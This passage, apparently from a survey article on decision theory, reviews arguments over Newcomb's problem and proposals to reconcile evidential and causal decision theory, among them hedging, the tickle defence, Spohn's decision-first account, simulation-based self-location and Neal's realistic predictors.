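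Hedging between EDT and CDT doesn't always help EDT. MacAskill argued in 2016 that accounting for uncertainty about which theory is correct provides strong new arguments for CDT. Hedging also leaves the two theories in conflict and makes your decision depend on the stakes, which for an altruist include how many people elsewhere are like you.

### Who weighs the weighing

A person who isn't certain of EDT or CDT probably won't be certain of a formula for combining them either. Nozick noted in a footnote that if incomplete confidence in one principle is a reason to combine it with others, then incomplete confidence in the combination seems to be a reason to add any further principle you find credible.

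To deal with uncertainty about EDT and CDT, you need a second-order theory. You should be uncertain about that too, so you need a third-order theory, and so on. You can't stop this regress by insisting that every reasonable second-order theory recommends hedging, because under one candidate, My Favourite Theory, you follow the first-order theory you think most likely. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge, but assume for the sake of argument that it can be solved.

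They also find it hard to say what "ought" means in the claim that you ought to hedge. Philosophers who discuss moral uncertainty can say that moral theories are about what you morally ought to do, and that hedging is what you rationally ought to do. EDT and CDT are already theories of what you rationally ought to do, so this distinction isn't available.

Nozick also asked which principle each one would recommend following, imagining pills that make people consistently follow one or another. If people will face many Newcomb problems with large prizes, he thought, CDT will recommend the EDT pill because of its effects. If they will instead face many cases like that of the man with the scholarly gene, followers of EDT will keep giving up benefits to avoid bad news, and EDT will recommend the CDT pill. He concluded that perhaps no single principle is best in every possible world, and saw adjustable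 weights as a way to fit a principle to the actual world.

His own formula can be put through the same test, using the scores for EDT and CDT from earlier cases. When the opaque box has already been stocked and you know which problem you face, the weighted rule recommends itself for the usual near-automatic reason. The two remaining cases are harder for it:

| Weight on EDT | Transparent boxes, before you look | Ordinary problem, before the predictor examines you |
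|---|---|---|
| **Above 1/980** | Prefers a one-box rule to itself | Recommends itself |
| **Below 1/980** | Recommends itself | Prefers a one-box rule to itself |

No choice of weights for EDT and CDT lets the weighted rule endorse itself in both the transparent and the ordinary case. In the transparent case, everyone who follows the rule will take both boxes after looking, because EDT and CDT then agree. But before looking, someone who weights them equally values a rule of always taking one box at $489,000 more than keeping the weighted rule. Someone who gives EDT very little weight avoids this problem, but she takes both boxes in the ordinary case and so, like a causalist, would pay to change her rule before the examination.

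### When self-knowledge removes the evidence

Some evidentialists have tried to show that EDT recommends taking both boxes. Suppose your left little finger tingles exactly when the million is in the box. Once you know whether it is tingling, your choice gives you no further evidence about the contents, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, uses a case like this to explain the "tickle" defence.

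Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated decision-maker always has something as informative as the tingle. If someone can predict your choice, there is presumably a common cause behind the choice and the prediction. If you are rational, that cause can affect your choice only through your beliefs and desires. Once you know what these are, you already have all the evidence about the box that your choice could provide. Philosophers call this self-knowledge a "metatickle". If T is the metatickle, then

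Cr(full | one-box, T) = Cr(full | two-box, T)

and EDT favours two-boxing by $1,000.

This changes the problem, because you can no longer expect the predictor to be 99% accurate about you whichever act you choose. If the box is equally likely to be full either way, your credence that the predictor is right given one-boxing and your credence that it is right given two-boxing must add up to 1, so they can't both be 0.99. If Eells is right, EDT and CDT conflict only for people who don't fully know their own beliefs and desires.

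Where the defence works, it also lets EDT endorse itself in the transparent case. Before looking, an evidentialist with complete self-knowledge would learn nothing about the prediction from adopting a one-box rule, so she would rank EDT $1,000 above that rule. But she could no longer claim that evidentialists end up richer than two-boxers.

Huttegger thinks Eells and Richard Jeffrey, who gave a similar argument, said too little about how deliberation produces the metatickle. Skyrms modelled the process and found that it can lead an evidentialist to one-box anyway. In his model, she keeps raising her credence that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher value under EDT. Her two conditional credences that the box is full start far apart and get closer as she becomes more certain of either act.

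EDT favours one-boxing as long as the two credences differ by more than 0.001, the ratio of the two prizes. Suppose the gap is 3.2 × p × (1 − p), where p is her credence that she will take both boxes. If she begins undecided, the gap is 0.8, so she moves towards one-boxing. She stops when the gap falls to 0.001 and the acts are equally good. There p is about 0.0003, so she is almost certain that she will take one box. She ends up two-boxing only if she was almost certain from the start that she would.

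Huttegger avoids this result by dropping an assumption that Skyrms shared with Eells and Jeffrey, and describes plausible models in which deliberation leads an agent who follows EDT to two-box. Skyrms's obstacle depends on tying the gap to how certain the agent is of her act. If the gap instead kept shrinking as she deliberated, it would eventually fall below 0.001 even while she was undecided, and EDT would then favour taking both boxes.

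Huttegger's claim is limited, because the theories can still conflict when a person expects not to be fully effective as an agent. For example, she may think that something other than her reasoning may determine which box she reaches for. The approach also requires her to have credences about her own acts while she deliberates, and Spohn and Levi both reject such credences.

### Changing what counts as a cause

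In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) tries to reconcile the theories by rethinking causation. He starts from David Lewis's view that your credence in an outcome should normally match the objective chance you believe it has. Lewis allowed an exception for direct evidence about the future. If a coin is fair but a reliable crystal ball shows it landing heads, you should expect heads.

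Price thinks Newcomb problems involve similar evidence, except that it is conditional on what you do. He argues that Lewis's exception therefore commits Lewis, a leading causalist, to EDT's advice in some decision problems. To remove the tension, Price adapts a suggestion of Ned Hall's about chance. Hall held that when you have a working crystal ball, the chances are unusual, so your credence can still follow them. Price says that causation is likewise unusual in a Newcomb problem, because part of what makes something causation is that beliefs about it should guide the conditional credences EDT uses. On this view, EDT and CDT are two aspects of one theory, which recommends one-boxing in the most "supernatural" versions of the problem and two-boxing in more realistic ones.

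Price expects critics to call this a verbal trick, since relabelling something as a cause can't make an irrational act rational. A two-boxer can accept his use of the word "cause" and still insist that the box was already full or empty when she chose. To persuade her, Price has to show that her ordinary concept of a cause was always tied to the question of how to act. If he succeeds, the only remaining dispute is about which versions of the problem are supernatural enough to make one-boxing rational.

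A more cautious approach keeps the ordinary idea of causation but allows for doubt about whether your choice has a causal effect. According to Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, you should take both boxes if you know that your choice doesn't affect the contents, but you have reason to take one if you can't rule out that it does. They make the same point about a case like the Smoking Lesion problem, where you could smoke for pleasure if you knew that smoking was harmless, but would be wise not to if you weren't sure.

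CDT can account for doubt about whether your choice influences the boxes' contents. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, one-boxing would be $799,000 better in expectation if your choice had such influence and $1,000 worse if it didn't. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing once your credence in this influence exceeds 1 in 800. Many people who feel drawn to one-boxing may have a doubt of this size without noticing it. But Newcomb's problem, as philosophers usually state it, rules out this doubt, so EDT and CDT still conflict there.

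### Deciding before the prediction

Spohn argues in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012) that causalists should take one box. He distinguishes a decision from the act that carries it out, and allows the decision to have effects of its own. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows why this might matter. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a while, and you get the money for the intention whether or not you drink it.

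On Spohn's account of Newcomb's problem, your decision influences both the prediction and your later act. CDT should therefore evaluate the decision, whose effects include what the predictor puts in the box. CDT then favours deciding to take one box, just as it favoured adopting a one-boxing rule before the examination. When you stand in front of the boxes, you do what you decided.

Spohn's argument works only if the decision comes before the prediction, and Neal and many causalists deny that it must. The argument is plausible for people who have already made up their minds, but EDT and CDT still conflict for anyone who can reconsider after the prediction.

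### Whether you are the simulation

A causalist may also take one box because, as some defenders of FDT said about Bomb, she can't be sure that she isn't the predictor's simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, begin with someone who is 50% confident that she is. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. CDT therefore favours one-boxing by

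0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT favours one-boxing whenever the agent's credence that she is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. This requires her to care, while simulated, about what the real person receives, and critics of functional decision theory deny that a selfish simulation would. If any detail revealed that she was the real person, CDT would favour taking both boxes.

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the idea extends to other problems and less accurate predictors. A predictor that is right 75% of the time might toss a coin, then fill the box at random if it lands heads and simulate you if it lands tails. You choose once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, because the simulation also chooses. Philosophers disagree about the probabilities in such cases. "Halfers" say that heads and tails are equally likely, so you have a 1/4 chance of being the simulation.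 "Thirders" say that tails is twice as likely because it involves twice as many choices, so your chance is 1/3. CDT recommends one-boxing with either figure.

They prove that, under certain conditions, a generalized form of thirding makes CDT permit the policy that would have looked best by EDT's standard from an earlier standpoint. Some of their examples involve no actual simulation. In one, the probability that a woman's twin cooperates follows a curve as her own probability of cooperating changes. She can treat the twin as running three simulations of her and usually doing what most of them do. In that model, her credence that she is the real woman rather than a simulation is only 1/7.

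A causalist may wonder why she should think she might be a simulation if nobody is running one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps a person should identify with anything that is sure to act exactly as she does. A causalist can reject this substantial claim about personal identity without giving up CDT.

Their methods also require the other party's behaviour to depend at least continuously on yours, so a tiny change in your probability of one-boxing can't make that behaviour jump. In some cases without this continuity, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT compatible with the best policy. Nozick's rule that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who will choose at random violates the requirement if taken literally, because the slightest randomness would empty the box. They also assume that another party's actions at different times are independent samples from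 a single policy, and show that they can't relax this assumption. EDT and CDT therefore still conflict in problems that don't meet these conditions, and for anyone who knows she is real.

### Which predictors could exist

In his August 2026 paper, Neal argues that the right answer depends on how the predictor could actually work. Arif Ahmed wrote in 2014 that no real person would ever face Newcomb's problem, and José Luis Bermúdez challenged philosophers to describe a case in which a reasonable person would have the credences the problem requires. Neal responds by describing predictors that need no future technology.

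The predictor sorts people into categories and uses records of what earlier members of each category chose. Neal thinks it would be a coincidence if, for instance, philosophy graduate students took one box exactly as often as everyone else. The predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance for evidential decision theory (EDT) to recommend one-boxing.

It is harder to ensure that the participant's choice is evidence about her own box. The philosophy student in the story about the oracle could work out the prediction beforehand. A new student who has never heard her colleagues' opinions might instead treat her own choice as typical of the group, but if she used to be a military intelligence officer, she may think the predictor's record with philosophers reveals little about her. She can more plausibly consider herself an exception if the predictor is 90% accurate than if it is 99.99%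 accurate, because fewer people can be exceptions to the more accurate predictor. Neal argues that some realistic arrangements nevertheless meet the conditions.

In those arrangements, he thinks you should clearly take both boxes. He supports this with a simpler, "impersonal" version of the problem, in which he expects people's causal intuitions to be firmer. He considers the Prisoner's Dilemma and voting in a large election closer to this version, and on the usual assumptions about people's motives, he recommends neither cooperating nor voting. As he intends, EDT and CDT still disagree about what to choose when facing his realistic predictors, so a committed evidentialist can accept his description of them and take one box anyway.

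Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and may be impossible. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulation will be conscious and unable to tell that it isn't the real participant. CDT and EDT then both recommend one-boxing. Neal and Price therefore give similar advice about realistic and fantastic predictors, but Neal needs only ordinary causation, since the simulated person's choice affects what the predictor puts in the box. Neal also finds that choosing at random may be best if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations.

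Neal also considers the version Ahmed has used against CDT, which adds a bet on whether the predictor was right. He argues that no realistic predictor could produce this version. With a simulating predictor, CDT's advice may be unstable at first, but he thinks reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision. If he is right, followers of CDT needn't worry about facing the sure loss in this version. A critic can still ask whether CDT's advice would be rational if the case did arise, as philosophers have long asked about Newcomb's problem itself.
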